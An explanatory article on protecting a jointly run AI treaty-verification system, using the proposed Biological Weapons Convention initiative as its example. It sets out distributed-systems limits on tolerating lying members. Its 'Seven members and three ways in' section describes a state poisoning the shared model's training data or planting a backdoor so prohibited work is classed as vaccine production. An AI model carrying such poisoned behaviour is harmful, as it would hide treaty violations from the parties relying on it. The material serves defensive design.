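# Defending shared AI verification systems against members who supply false data

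## What a shared AI verification system is and how a member can deceive it

A shared AI verification system is an AI system that several parties run together to check whether they are all keeping an agreement. It relies largely on data the parties supply. The parties may be states under a treaty, but they could also be companies, laboratories or operators of sensor networks. Parties that trusted one another would have little need for such a system, so its designers must expect that a member will eventually supply false data. Defending the system means limiting the harm false data can do, finding the member responsible and, if necessary, removing that member.

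### The American proposal of 2025

On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectorate, and its members have never agreed on a way to check compliance. The United States refused to support the last major attempt to agree on one, in 2001. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) therefore describes the speech as a meaningful shift in the American position, and notes that Russia, which has often obstructed the treaty talks, called the idea "brilliant".

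Trump did not say what the system would examine, whose data it would use, who would run it or what would follow if it found a violation. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by someone who has taken part in the convention's meetings for 29 years, puts the passage at under two minutes of a 58-minute speech and reports that neither the White House nor the State Department released a document explaining it. At the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, the United States invited other countries to join the initiative, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

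Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave a fuller official account at an event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. He said that AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures", but most of the uses he listed were for other tasks: helping states fill in their reports, flagging problematic research, monitoring supply chains, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. His closing remarks on verification, as The Trench records them, did not mention AI. A scientific adviser from the Department of Energy came closer to the problem of false data, saying that the quality of the input data is critical to keeping such tools trustworthy.

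The treaty talks have continued separately. In February 2026 delegates broadly agreed that the convention's Review Conference in 2027 should set up a working group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but they disagreed about which articles verification should cover and whether its measures could be legally binding. By the end of the August session they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of their draft report, formally or informally, and had one week of negotiation left, on 7–11 December 2026. Richard Guthrie's daily reports, collected in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), record no discussion of the American AI proposal in August, though delegates did much of that session's work in private. The convention therefore has no agreed verification procedure that an AI system could fit into.

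### The data such a system would run on

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes what AI could do within the existing treaty. A system would read the reports that states file each year, together with public material like procurement notices, patents and scientific papers. It would flag oddities, such as a sudden change in what a laboratory buys or a facility that stops publishing. Human analysts would then review the flags and treat them as leads for further questions.

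The annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. They are the obvious source of data for a shared AI system, but there are few of them. Georgetown Security Studies Review, drawing on the 2025 annual report of the convention's support unit, counts 113 states that filed, of which 74 (65 per cent) kept their reports restricted. It is unclear which year the 113 refers to. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives the same number for 2024, while the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) gives 108 for 2025, as of 12 September. Either way, about 39 reports are public, in a treaty that had 189 parties in September 2025. An AI model trained only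 on the public reports would have data on about a fifth of the members, and most of the states it flagged as suspicious would be ones that had chosen to be open.

Even a full set of reports would not settle the matter, because, according to Guthrie, it is broadly agreed that they lack the detail needed to judge compliance. Fluegel explains that in biology the equipment and processes used to make a medicine can also make a weapon, so an observer cannot readily tell legitimate work from a covert programme. A verification system would have to rely on context, such as the purpose of a production run, and the state under examination is often the only source of that context.

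An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that bad actors, including states, could also feed the system false sources and misinformation. It suggests a low bar for flagging misbehaviour, random checks and periodic "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately attack the system to find its weaknesses. These precautions are sensible, but the article doesn't estimate how many lying members each can withstand, which a designer needs to know.

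Joint control makes the problem harder because it gives every member, including the dishonest ones, a part in running the system. But it also addresses the fear that a single owner will rig the results. The same article predicts that some governments would resist a system controlled by one country or company, which is a reason for the members to run it together. SIPRI's *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (2026) similarly pairs AI with distributed ledgers, which are records that many parties keep jointly, as a way to strengthen laboratory oversight, export controls and treaty reporting.

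### A working precedent from nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons, already works with declarations that may be false. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the agency compares three streams of information. The first is what the state reports about itself, by obligation or voluntarily. The second is what the agency collects itself, mainly through inspections. The third comes from open sources, the agency's databases and what states choose to pass on about other states.

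Nuclear accounting is an example of this comparison. A state files a list of the nuclear material at a facility, giving the type, quantity, location and form of each item. The agency compares the list with its inspectors' on-site measurements and calculates a material balance. A shortfall suggests loss or diversion. Analysts also consult a database that collects news reports, scientific articles and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each entry and an AI model ranks its likely relevance, but a person confirms or discards every one. The agency draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year.

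The inspectors' measurements make the arrangement strong, because a state that falsifies its list must also make it match figures it did not write. These measurements are an example of trusted reference data, meaning measurements or labels whose correctness does not depend on the member being examined. The BWC has no routine inspections and therefore no such measurements, leaving only a state's own reports and open sources to compare. The IAEA's third stream is also risky, because a state may invent the information it passes on about a rival.

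### Seven members and three ways in

In a hypothetical example, seven states, A to G, have agreed not to carry out a certain kind of pathogen research. Each is a member of the verification system, meaning a party that supplies data or votes to it; members could also be companies or AI agents. Each state runs sensors, most of them at its own laboratories and a few that observe its neighbours' sites, and sends the readings to one AI model that all seven share. Each has also contributed training data, which consists of past sensor records with labels such as "vaccine production" or "prohibited work". The model learns from these examples and flags suspected violations in the incoming readings. The members then vote on whether to uphold each flag.

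Suppose that G intends to break the agreement. Its earliest opportunity is to contribute training records that resemble its planned activity but are labelled "vaccine production", so that the model will learn to classify that pattern as harmless. Supplying training data chosen to make a model fail is called data poisoning. In a subtler version, called a backdoor, the model works correctly except when a particular cue appears.

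G can instead leave the training data alone and falsify the live readings. For example, G could run its laboratory at night while its sensors report an idle building. The model may be working correctly, but the readings it receives contain nothing suspicious.

If a flag still appears, G can vote to dismiss it, persuade or bribe F to do the same, or refuse to take part in the hope that the vote lacks a quorum.

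The three routes differ in how long the damage lasts and how visible it is. Poisoned training data can distort every later judgement the model makes, about any member, and may go unnoticed for months. A false reading affects the case at hand. A vote affects a single decision, and in an open ballot everyone can see how each member voted. A defence on one route can also be useless on another. Even the most careful voting procedure, for example, does not help when a poisoned model fails to raise a flag.

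### Four kinds of misconduct

G's behavior on any of these routes will be silence, equivocation, a consistent lie, false accusation, or a mixture of them. The distinctions matter because each leaves different evidence.

Silence means that a member withholds data or votes that it owes. The other members notice the gap at once but cannot tell its cause, since a broken sensor looks the same as one that G has switched off. The BWC has the same problem on a large scale: even in a year with 113 reports, 76 of its 189 parties would not have reported, and many of them may lack the staff to compile a report. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that the right response to gaps caused by limited capacity is to help.

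Equivocation means telling different members different things about the same matter. Suppose G tells A that a fermenter ran for two days and tells B that it ran for nine. A and B can expose the lie by comparing what they received, unless G can plausibly deny having sent one of the messages. Equivocation is possible only where members receive information separately, because G cannot give them different accounts if they all read the same entry in the same record.

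A consistent lie is the same false report sent to every other member. For example, G falsely tells all six others that the fermenter ran for two days. They cannot detect the lie by comparing messages, because the messages match. They need information that G did not supply, such as an inspector's measurement or a reading from a neighbour's sensor, and in many cases nobody will have any.

A member makes a false accusation when it claims that another member has broken the agreement or supplied false data, knowing that the claim is untrue. G might invent readings from a sensor near B's laboratory, or label records of B's legitimate work as prohibited. If B denies the charge, C can conclude that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Any defence against liars can therefore be misused by liars, because if the system penalises members on the strength of an accusation, G can get B penalised by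 lying. The defence therefore needs procedures for answering accusations as well as for making them.

### Why the tolerated fraction depends on the failure

Let n be the number of members and f the number of dishonest members. In the example, n is 7, and f is 1 if G acts alone. Computer scientists usually plan for Byzantine members, which may behave in any way, including lying, falling silent, changing tactics from day to day and colluding with other dishonest members. "Dishonest" here means the same as "Byzantine", so it can also describe a member that isn't lying deliberately. A cautious designer counts a member with badly faulty equipment in f because it can do everything a liar does.

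The fraction f/n of dishonest members that a system can tolerate depends on what those members are trying to do, as the vote in the example shows. Suppose that the seven members uphold a flag when at least q of them vote for it, that every honest member knows the truth and votes accordingly, and that everyone sees the same count. Dishonest members need q votes to uphold a false accusation on their own, so the rule withstands up to q − 1 of them. They can block a true flag if the 7 − f honest members number fewer than q, so the rule withstands up to 7 − q dishonest members in that case.

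| Votes needed to uphold a flag (q) | Dishonest members withstood if the failure is a false accusation upheld | Dishonest members withstood if the failure is a true violation dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 |

The two figures in each row add up to n − 1, which is six here, so raising protection against one failure lowers protection against the other by the same amount. For example, a group of seven that requires unanimity can tolerate six liars for one type of failure but none for the other.

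The number of dishonest members needed to cause other failures is different. G alone, one member in seven, can hide a breach by sending false readings from a laboratory where nobody else has a sensor. Changing q does not help, because the honest members base their votes on the same false readings. G's equivocation could also leave honest members with conflicting decisions. Under standard assumptions, the system can prevent this only if fewer than one third of the members are dishonest, which means at most two in seven. The number of dishonest members may not be a useful measure of the risk of a poisoned model, which depends on how much of the training data they supply and whether anyone else checks the labels. A member with one vote in seven may have contributed half of the examples.

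## How many liars a group can tolerate and still agree

The seven states in the example need to reach the same decision on each flag, and an equivocating member can prevent that. Suppose each state runs its own copy of the AI model because none trusts another to host it. If G sends different readings to different states, the copies may raise different flags even though every copy works correctly. A single shared record would prevent this, but somebody has to keep it. If the members keep it jointly, they must first agree on what goes into it.

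In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) asked when a group of computers can agree on the same values by exchanging messages in pairs, even if some of them are faulty. They proved that three computers cannot tolerate one faulty one, although engineers had generally assumed they could, according to a later note on the work. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the problem as a story, from which Byzantine members take their name. Several generals surround a city and must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat, but some of them are traitors.

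One example in the 1982 paper is a missile defence system in which several computers process one radar's reading. A faulty radar can send them different values. Connecting all the computers to the same wire does not solve this, because one computer may read a weak signal as a 0 and another as a 1. The computers therefore have to compare what they received.

### What agreement and liveness mean

There are two versions of the task. In broadcast, one member, the sender, has a report, and all the others must record the same version of it. In consensus, every member starts with an input of its own, such as a vote on a flag, and the group must settle on one result. A protocol is the set of rules that honest members follow in exchanging messages and reaching a decision. It should have three properties:

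- Agreement: no two honest members reach different decisions.
- Liveness: every honest member eventually reaches a decision.
- Validity: in broadcast, if the sender is honest, every honest member records what it sent. In consensus, if all honest members start with the same input, that input is the decision.

The definitions don't cover what dishonest members decide, because no protocol can control that. A protocol must satisfy all the definitions at once, since any one of them is easy to satisfy alone. A group that never decides anything never disagrees, and a group that dismisses every flag has both agreement and liveness. Validity rules out such trivial solutions, but it does not make a report true. If G sends everyone the same lie, the broadcast succeeds when everyone records that lie.

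A group that can broadcast can often also reach consensus. Each member broadcasts its input, so all honest members hold the same list, which Pease and colleagues call "interactive consistency". Each honest member then applies the same rule to the list, such as taking the majority. Whether the result satisfies validity depends on how many inputs come from liars.

### Why three members cannot cope with one liar

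We assume for now that every message arrives promptly and unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that members notice when an expected message is missing. Messages are not digitally signed, so a member can claim to have heard anything from anyone.

In a group of only A, B and G, G has to report how many days its fermenter ran. G tells A "two," but B tells A, "G told me nine." If B is the liar, G is honest and validity requires A to record two. If G is the liar, it did tell B nine, and B is relaying this accurately. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must record two in both.

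B has the same problem. G tells it "nine," but A tells it that G said "two." Since A might be the liar, B has to record nine. So when G is the liar, A records two and B records nine, and they don't agree.

This argument covers only a single round of comparing notes. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust such informal reasoning because it often leads to errors in this field, and refer them to the 1980 paper, whose rigorous proof allows any number of rounds. *Byzantine agreement is impossible for n ≤ 3f* (2019), a post on the computer science blog Decentralized Thoughts, presents a shorter kind of proof that depends on the liar's ability to simulate other members. A version for broadcast follows.

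Suppose some protocol did work for three members. Take two copies of each member's honest program and connect the six copies in a ring, in the order A1, B1, G1, A2, B2, G2. Each copy has one neighbour of each of the other two types, so it runs exactly as it would in a group of three. Let G1 start with the report "nine" and G2 with the report "two".

- A1 and G2 are neighbours. As far as they can tell, they are the honest members of a group of three in which a dishonest B is simulating the other four programs. By validity, A1 records two.
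- B1 and G1 are neighbours, and a dishonest A could be simulating the rest. By validity, B1 records nine.
- A1 and B1 are also neighbours, and a dishonest G could be simulating the rest. By agreement, A1 and B1 record the same number.

These three results contradict one another, so no such protocol exists, however many rounds of messages it allows.

### From three members to 3f + 1

The result for larger groups follows from the result for three. If a protocol let six members tolerate two liars, three members could run it by each playing two of the six parts. One liar among the three would control only two parts, so the three could tolerate a liar, which is impossible. The same reasoning rules out tolerating f liars in any group of 3f or fewer members, because the members can be split into three sets of at most f each. A group therefore needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars.

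Pease and colleagues also gave a protocol that works whenever n is at least 3f + 1, so the bound is exact. A group of four to six members can tolerate one liar, a group of seven to nine can tolerate two, and a group of ten can tolerate three.

Lamport and colleagues found that the limit is the same when agreement need only be approximate, as with generals who must attack within ten minutes of one another. If three generals could manage this despite a traitor, the commander could order an attack at 1:00 to mean "attack" and one at 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on a time close to either hour would know which was meant, and one who settled on a time in between could ask the other lieutenant. They would then have exact agreement, which is impossible for three generals when one is a traitor. Members therefore need as many honest colleagues to agree approximately on a fermenter's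 running time as to agree on it exactly. *Beyond One Third Byzantine Failures* (2015) reports that Karlin and Yao showed that one third is still the limit for protocols in which members make random choices.

### Four members and one equivocating sender

Adding C to the group of A, B and G makes the problem solvable in two rounds. In round one, the sender gives its report to the other three. In round two, each of the three tells the other two what it received. Each then holds three versions of the report and records the one that appears at least twice, or "no report" if all three differ.

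Suppose that G tells A and B that the fermenter ran for two days, but tells C that it ran for nine. The members exchange nine messages:

| Message | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round one: G reports | two | two | nine |
| Round two: A passes on | – | two | two |
| Round two: B passes on | two | – | two |
| Round two: C passes on | nine | nine | – |
| Majority of the three versions | two | two | two |

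All three honest members record two. If G had said two to A, five to B and nine to C, each of them would hold the same three numbers and record "no report". If G had sent nothing to C, C would use an agreed default value and pass that on. G can influence what the others record, but all three will still record the same thing.

G can also lie when passing on someone else's report. Suppose A honestly tells B, C and G that its fermenter was idle, and G then tells B and C that A said nine days. B has "idle" from A and C and "nine days" from G, so it records "idle", and C does the same. Validity holds because the honest versions outnumber the false one.

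The members do not all learn who lied. In the table, C knows that G equivocated, since A and B both contradict what G told C and at most one member is dishonest. A cannot be sure, because it would have received the same three messages if G had been honest and C had misreported. Pease and colleagues point out that their method need not identify the faulty members. The group can therefore agree on a value without having grounds to punish anyone.

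Tolerating more liars takes more rounds and many more messages. Members have to pass on both what the sender told them and what others claim to have heard, which takes f + 1 rounds to tolerate f liars. For seven members and two liars, the method in the 1982 paper uses 6 messages in the first round, 30 in the second and 120 in the third, a total of 156 for a single report. Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, found a method whose message count grows much more slowly with the size of the group, but it needs more rounds. They also proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in f rounds or fewer, whatever information the members exchange.

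### When members lack direct lines

The protocol above assumes that every member can contact every other directly. If A and E cannot, their messages have to pass through other members, who may alter them. Suppose up to two members are dishonest and A sends its report to E along four routes that share no intermediaries. Liars on two of the routes can make the same change to the report, leaving E with two copies of each version and no way to tell which one A sent. With five routes, at least three copies arrive intact, so E can accept the majority version.

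To tolerate f liars, members without signatures generally need 2f + 1 separate paths between each pair. With seven states and f = 2, two states with no direct line would need all five of the others to relay their messages, each by a separate route. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, proved that agreement is possible exactly when the liars are fewer than a third of the members and fewer than half the network's connectivity, the smallest number of members whose loss would split the network. Tseng and Vaidya (2012), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, note that the path condition applies to two-way links and is not necessary when some links are one-way.

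### What signatures change

A digital signature is a code attached to a message that anyone can check but only the signer can produce. If G signs "two" for A and "nine" for B, A and B can show each other the messages and see that G contradicted itself. Both can then record "sender faulty", so three members can now tolerate one liar.

The ring proof fails in this case because a dishonest G can no longer simulate A and B without their signing keys. Roughgarden points out in lecture notes that the one-third limit assumes members have no such keys, so it doesn't conflict with protocols that use them. However, members must know in advance which key belongs to whom, because a liar that passed off its own key as B's could again impersonate B. States could exchange keys in person when they join the agreement.

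Even with signatures, a group needs a rule about timing to be sure of agreeing. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains why with a simple protocol in which the sender signs a value and everyone forwards it once. A dishonest sender can stay silent until the last round and then send its signed value to only one member. That member accepts the value but has no time to forward it, so the others conclude that the sender sent nothing.

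Dolev and Strong's broadcast closes this gap by requiring later messages to carry more signatures. At the end of round k, a member accepts a value only if it bears the signatures of k different members, including the sender. The member then adds its own signature and forwards the value to everyone in the next round. After f + 1 rounds, a member records the value if it has accepted exactly one, and otherwise records that the sender is faulty.

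Suppose F and G are the liars among seven members, so the protocol runs for three rounds. G has sent everyone "two" and wants A alone to accept "nine" as well. If G waits until round three to show A "nine", the message needs three signatures. F and G can provide only two, so the third must come from an honest member, and any honest member that signed "nine" also sent it to everyone. If F and G show A "nine" in round two with both their signatures, A has time to forward it in round three. In both cases, either all the honest members accept "nine" or none do.

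This argument works for any number of liars, because a chain of f + 1 signatures always includes an honest one. Even if five of the seven members are dishonest, the other two will record the same version of every report. However, each member needs a reliable clock to know which round it is, and must be sure that an honest member's message will arrive before the round ends.

A group can tolerate fewer liars when it handles several reports at once. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement* shows that agreement protocols that use signed messages cannot tolerate a third or more of the members lying if even two runs happen in parallel with the same keys and nothing else to tell them apart. A liar could take a signature from one run and present it in another, so each signed message should state which run it belongs to.

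The other condition concerns people who read the result later, such as a UN body that took no part in the exchange. A signature chain shows who signed a value but not when the chain arrived, and the protocol depends on rejecting chains that arrive too late. The method therefore fails for passive or offline readers once half the members are dishonest, as Decentralized Thoughts explains. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* gives the tolerable share of dishonest members as 99 per cent when readers are always online and talking to others, and 49 per cent when readers are sometimes offline and send nothing.

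### Why consensus still needs an honest majority

Signatures prevent a member from misquoting others, but not from signing a false input of its own. This doesn't matter in broadcast, where a dishonest sender may send anything as long as everyone records the same thing, but it matters in consensus, because validity requires the group to adopt the honest members' input when they all have the same one.

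Suppose three members of a group of six may be dishonest. A, B and C vote to uphold a flag, while D, E and F vote to dismiss it. A, B and C cannot rule out that the other three are lying, so validity requires them to uphold the flag. D, E and F can reason the same way about A, B and C, so they must dismiss it. The group splits even though all six followed the protocol. The same problem arises whenever half of the members may be dishonest.

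An honest majority is also sufficient. *Synch Consensus* (2025), a set of University of New Mexico lecture notes, gives a method in which signed messages provide all honest members with the same collection of inputs, including every honest member's, and each then takes the majority. If fewer than half the members are dishonest and all the honest members submit the same input, that input always wins. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes tolerating f liars among 2f + 1 members as optimal for agreement with signatures and a clock, so a group of seven can tolerate three liars.

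Published figures differ for what looks like one problem. Pease and colleagues proved that a group using signed messages can tolerate any number of faulty members, while the later note on their paper gives 2f + 1 as enough members to tolerate f faulty ones. Any number can be tolerated if the group only has to record each member's report consistently, and the 2f + 1 figure applies when it also has to turn those reports into a joint decision.

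*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) mentions that the majority requirement can be avoided if a separate sender signs the initial values. In a verification system, a sealed sensor could sign its own readings before any state handled them. A dishonest member could then withhold a reading but could not invent a different one. However, members would have to trust the sensor instead, and signed readings do not help with votes, which are judgements the members make themselves.

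### When messages can be late

The results so far assume that members know how long a message can take. On a real network, an outage or an attack can delay honest messages, and a receiver cannot tell a slow member from a silent one. Dwork and colleagues studied two conditions that they call partial synchrony. In one, the network is unreliable for an unknown period and then delivers every message within a fixed time. In the other, there is always a maximum delay, but the members do not know it. Under both conditions the limit returns to one third, even with signatures.

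A group of seven members with three liars, E, F and G, illustrates their proof. A and B initially favour dismissing a flag, C and D favour upholding it, and messages between the two pairs happen to be slow. The liars tell A and B that they also want to dismiss the flag, and behave as though they had heard nothing from C and D. A and B cannot wait indefinitely, because C and D may have crashed and the protocol is supposed to work with up to three members missing. Everyone they can hear from favours dismissal, so they dismiss the flag. Meanwhile, the liars tell C and D that they want to uphold the flag, and C and D uphold it for the same reason. By the time the delayed messages arrive, the honest members have made opposite decisions.

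Signatures could not have prevented this, because nobody forged or altered a message. They would only let A and C prove afterwards that the liars had signed contradictory statements. With a reliable deadline, A and B would have heard from C and D in time.

A designer could therefore set a deadline and treat anyone who misses it as faulty. Dwork and colleagues object that if the deadline is too short, the group may soon count all its members as faulty. This is less of a problem for a treaty than for a computer network, because a message that normally takes seconds will almost certainly arrive within a week, and a body that works to a yearly cycle, as the IAEA does, can wait that long. In four weeks, seven states that allowed a week for each round could complete a signed broadcast that withstands three liars. If a cyberattack cut a state off for a week, the others would still have to count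 that state as one of the three.

### Quorums of five

A quorum is the number of votes a group requires before it acts. A quorum of four out of seven was enough to withstand three liars as long as everyone saw the same count. If members collect votes separately, liars can send different votes to different members.

In a group of seven with a quorum of four, A might collect votes to uphold a flag from A, B, C and G, while D collects votes to dismiss it from D, E, F and G. Both decisions reach a quorum because G dishonestly votes both ways. With a quorum of five, any two groups of five voters share at least three members, since 5 + 5 − 7 = 3. If at most two members are dishonest, at least one of those three is honest and will not vote both ways, so contradictory decisions cannot both reach a quorum.

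The quorum must also be small enough for the honest members to reach without help, or the liars can block every decision by staying silent. With two liars among seven, the five honest members are just enough. Any two groups of q members share at least 2q − n members. This overlap must be greater than f, so q must be greater than (n + f)/2, a threshold that already appears in the 1980 paper. The quorum also cannot be larger than n − f, the number of honest members. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3f, so fewer than one-third of the members can be liars. With three liars among seven, the group would need six votes to rule out contradictory decisions but would have only four honest voters.

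Dwork and colleagues' protocol for signed messages uses quorums in this way. With seven members and f = 2, a temporary leader may propose a result only after five members have signed statements that they find it acceptable. Members who receive the proposal and the five statements commit to the result and confirm this to the leader, who treats it as final after five confirmations. At least three of those five members are honest and will stay committed, which leaves at most four free to accept a different result, one fewer than a new proposal needs. If the leader is dishonest or its messages are lost, the next member takes over. The protocol never produces conflicting decisions, however late the messages are. Once the network becomes reliable, all honest members decide within 4(n + 1) rounds, or 32 for seven members.

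A group can also choose to protect against contradictory decisions more strongly than against deadlock. If seven members require six votes for a decision, any two groups of six share at least five members, so even four liars cannot produce contradictory decisions. But two silent members are enough to block every decision. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* recommends stating the two tolerances separately, because the single figure usually given is the smaller of the two. For a verification body, contradictory rulings on whether a state has broken a treaty may be worse than a late ruling, which would be a reason to require six votes. A state that expects to be accused would also prefer that rule, since it would need only one ally to block a ruling.

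### With no timing assumption at all

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that if messages can take any length of time and even one member may crash, no deterministic protocol (one without random choices) can guarantee that members will agree and eventually reach a decision. This holds even if every member is honest and the network eventually delivers every message.

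The first of the proof's two steps is to show that either outcome is still possible from at least one starting position. Starting positions can be arranged in a row, from one that must end in dismissal to one that must end in upholding the flag, so that each differs from the next in only one member's vote. If every position had a fixed outcome, two neighbours in the row would have opposite outcomes. But if the member whose vote differs crashes before sending anything, the others cannot tell the two positions apart and must decide the same way in both. At least one starting position must therefore allow either outcome.

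The second step is to show that the delays can keep the outcome open. Fischer and colleagues prove that from any open position, and for any message waiting for delivery, some order of events delivers that message and leaves the outcome open. Repeating this delivers every message in turn, but nobody ever decides.

Such groups can still agree in practice. The sequence of delays that prevents agreement may be very unlikely, and the paper suggests either making realistic assumptions about timing or requiring only that a decision come with probability 1. Michael Rabin's *Byzantine Generals* takes the second approach. Members in its protocol make random choices, and they reach agreement in a small expected number of rounds even without timing assumptions. Protocols of this kind again work only if fewer than a third of the members are liars.

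A designer who expects a mostly reliable network might want the higher tolerance of a clocked protocol and some protection when the clock fails. According to *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019), one protocol can withstand *s* liars on a reliable network and *a* liars on an unreliable one only if *a* + 2*s* is less than *n*, the number of members. Seven members who tolerate three liars on a reliable network therefore cannot tolerate even one on an unreliable network, since 1 + 6 is not less than 7. Eight members could tolerate three and one. The seven could instead use a protocol that tolerates two liars under both conditions.

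Most of these limits date from the 1980s. Newer work such as Ducros, Loss and Rambaud (2026), in *Strong Efficiency Lower Bounds for Byzantine Agreement*, concerns how many rounds and how much communication agreement requires. For a group of seven, the limits are as follows:

| Assumptions | Task | Largest f tolerated when n = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable clock, no signatures, five separate paths between members | Broadcast or consensus | 2 |
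| Reliable clock and signatures | Broadcast, with everyone online | Any number |
| Reliable clock and signatures | Consensus on members' own inputs | 3 |
| Unpredictable delays that eventually end, with or without signatures | Consensus | 2 |
| Unpredictable delays that eventually end, and members that may crash but never lie | Consensus | 3 crashed members |
| No timing assumption, random choices allowed | Consensus with probability 1 | 2 |
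| No timing assumption, no random choices | Consensus | 0, even if the only fault is a crash |

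## When members agree on a report that is false

Suppose G's fermenter ran for nine days, but G sends the other six states a signed statement that it ran for two. Every honest state records "two", every copy of the AI model receives "two", and no flag appears.

### Why comparing messages cannot expose a consistent lie

No agreement protocol could have done better. The argument has four steps:

1. What an honest member does in a protocol depends only on its own input, the messages it receives and any random choices it makes.
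2. A consistent liar can send exactly the messages that an honest member would send if the false report were true. G only has to run the honest program with "two" as its input.
3. If nobody else knows anything about the fermenter, A to F have the same inputs and receive the same messages whether G is hiding a nine-day run or honestly reporting a two-day one. They must therefore act the same way in both cases.
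4. When G is honest, validity requires the others to record "two", and they should not accuse G of anything. They will therefore also record "two" and accuse nobody when G is lying.

The argument does not depend on the number of members, so a thousand honest states would be no better off than six. Extra rounds of messages only repeat G's statement, and signatures only prove that G made it. A proof in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) uses the same substitution, replacing some honest participants with faulty ones that "behave exactly like non-faulty processes", and the others cannot tell the difference.

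A designer can target only the third step, by giving other members independent information, such as a measurement of the same run or a record of how much growth medium G bought.

### What stronger kinds of validity add

Validity, as defined so far, requires a group to adopt an input that all its honest members share. There are stronger versions, and the question is whether any of them would exclude G's lie. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many of them. The table below uses descriptive names because "strong validity" means one thing in that paper and another in work that follows Neiger.

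Suppose only G has a sensor on its territory. For the group to decide by consensus, A to F each need an input of their own. The only figure they have is the one G sent, so each of them enters "two".

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Effect on G's false "two" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If all members are honest and have the same input, the group adopts it | No requirement, because G is dishonest |
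| Unanimity | If all honest members have the same input, the group adopts it | The group must adopt "two" |
| Honest-input | The decision is the input of some honest member | The group must adopt "two" |
| Range | The decision lies between the lowest and highest honest inputs | The group must adopt "two" |
| Median | The decision is close to the median of the honest inputs | The group must adopt "two" or something close to it |
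| Plurality | The decision is the most common honest input | The group must adopt "two" |
| External | The decision passes a fixed test | The group may adopt "two" if it passes |

Most of the stronger conditions require the group to accept the lie. In these definitions, a member is honest if it follows the protocol, and A follows it by repeating in good faith what G told it. If A to F entered "no reading" instead, honest-input validity would exclude "two", but it would also exclude every true report that a state makes about a site only it can see.

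Under external validity, as *Prioritized-MVBA* (2024) explains, the application supplies a yes-or-no test, and honest members accept only a value that passes it. Civit and colleagues mention blockchains, where the test typically rejects a transaction that spends the same money twice. A verification system could require that a report carry G's signature and that the running time match G's purchases of growth medium. Comparing the running time with purchases helps only if the purchase figures come from someone else, such as the supplier, because G can falsify both if it provides both.

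Weakening the validity condition does not let a group tolerate more liars when messages may be late (partial synchrony). Civit and colleagues prove that once a third of the members may be dishonest, the group can meet only validity conditions that it could also satisfy by always making the same decision, such as dismissing every flag.

### Ten possible values need eleven members

Unanimity validity offers little protection when several states have measured the fermenter for themselves. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a group agreeing on a room's temperature. Honest members' thermometers give slightly different readings, so their inputs are not unanimous, and the condition then allows the group to settle on a figure that a liar proposed.

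Honest-input validity would prevent this, but it needs more members. Neiger (1993) showed in *Distributed Consensus Revisited* that the number of honest members required depends on how many values are possible. Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) state in *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity* that if there are m possible values, no protocol works when n is m × f or less.

Suppose the fermenter ran for a whole number of days from zero to nine. Ten states each report a different number, and one of them may be lying. The group cannot safely choose any of the numbers, because the liar may have reported it while otherwise following the protocol. With eleven states, at least two must report the same number, and since only one state can be lying, an honest state reported that number. Tolerating two liars takes 21 states, so that at least three must report the same number. Signatures do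 not lower these figures, because the liars have not forged anything.

Under this bound, a group of seven can tolerate one liar if there are at most six possible values, two liars if there are at most three, and three liars if there are only two. (Without signatures, liars must also make up less than one third of the group.) A designer can therefore make the group tolerate more liars by allowing fewer possible answers. For example, seven states can tolerate two liars if they report only "under three days", "three to seven" or "over seven", but they cannot tolerate even one if there are ten possible answers.

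Fitzi and Garay (2002) showed that the bound is exact in *Efficient and Player-Optimal Strong Consensus*, which presented efficient protocols and matching lower bounds. The only earlier solution that worked with the minimum number of members and without cryptographic assumptions needed exponentially growing computation and communication.

A group can also avoid the bound by accepting that it may reach no result. Under this property, which Constantinescu and colleagues call intrusion tolerance, honest members agree either on an honest input or on a symbol for "none". One such rule accepts a number only if at least f + 1 members reported it. But unrounded measurements, such as 8.9 and 9.1 days, rarely match exactly, so a group that applied this rule to them would nearly always end with "none".

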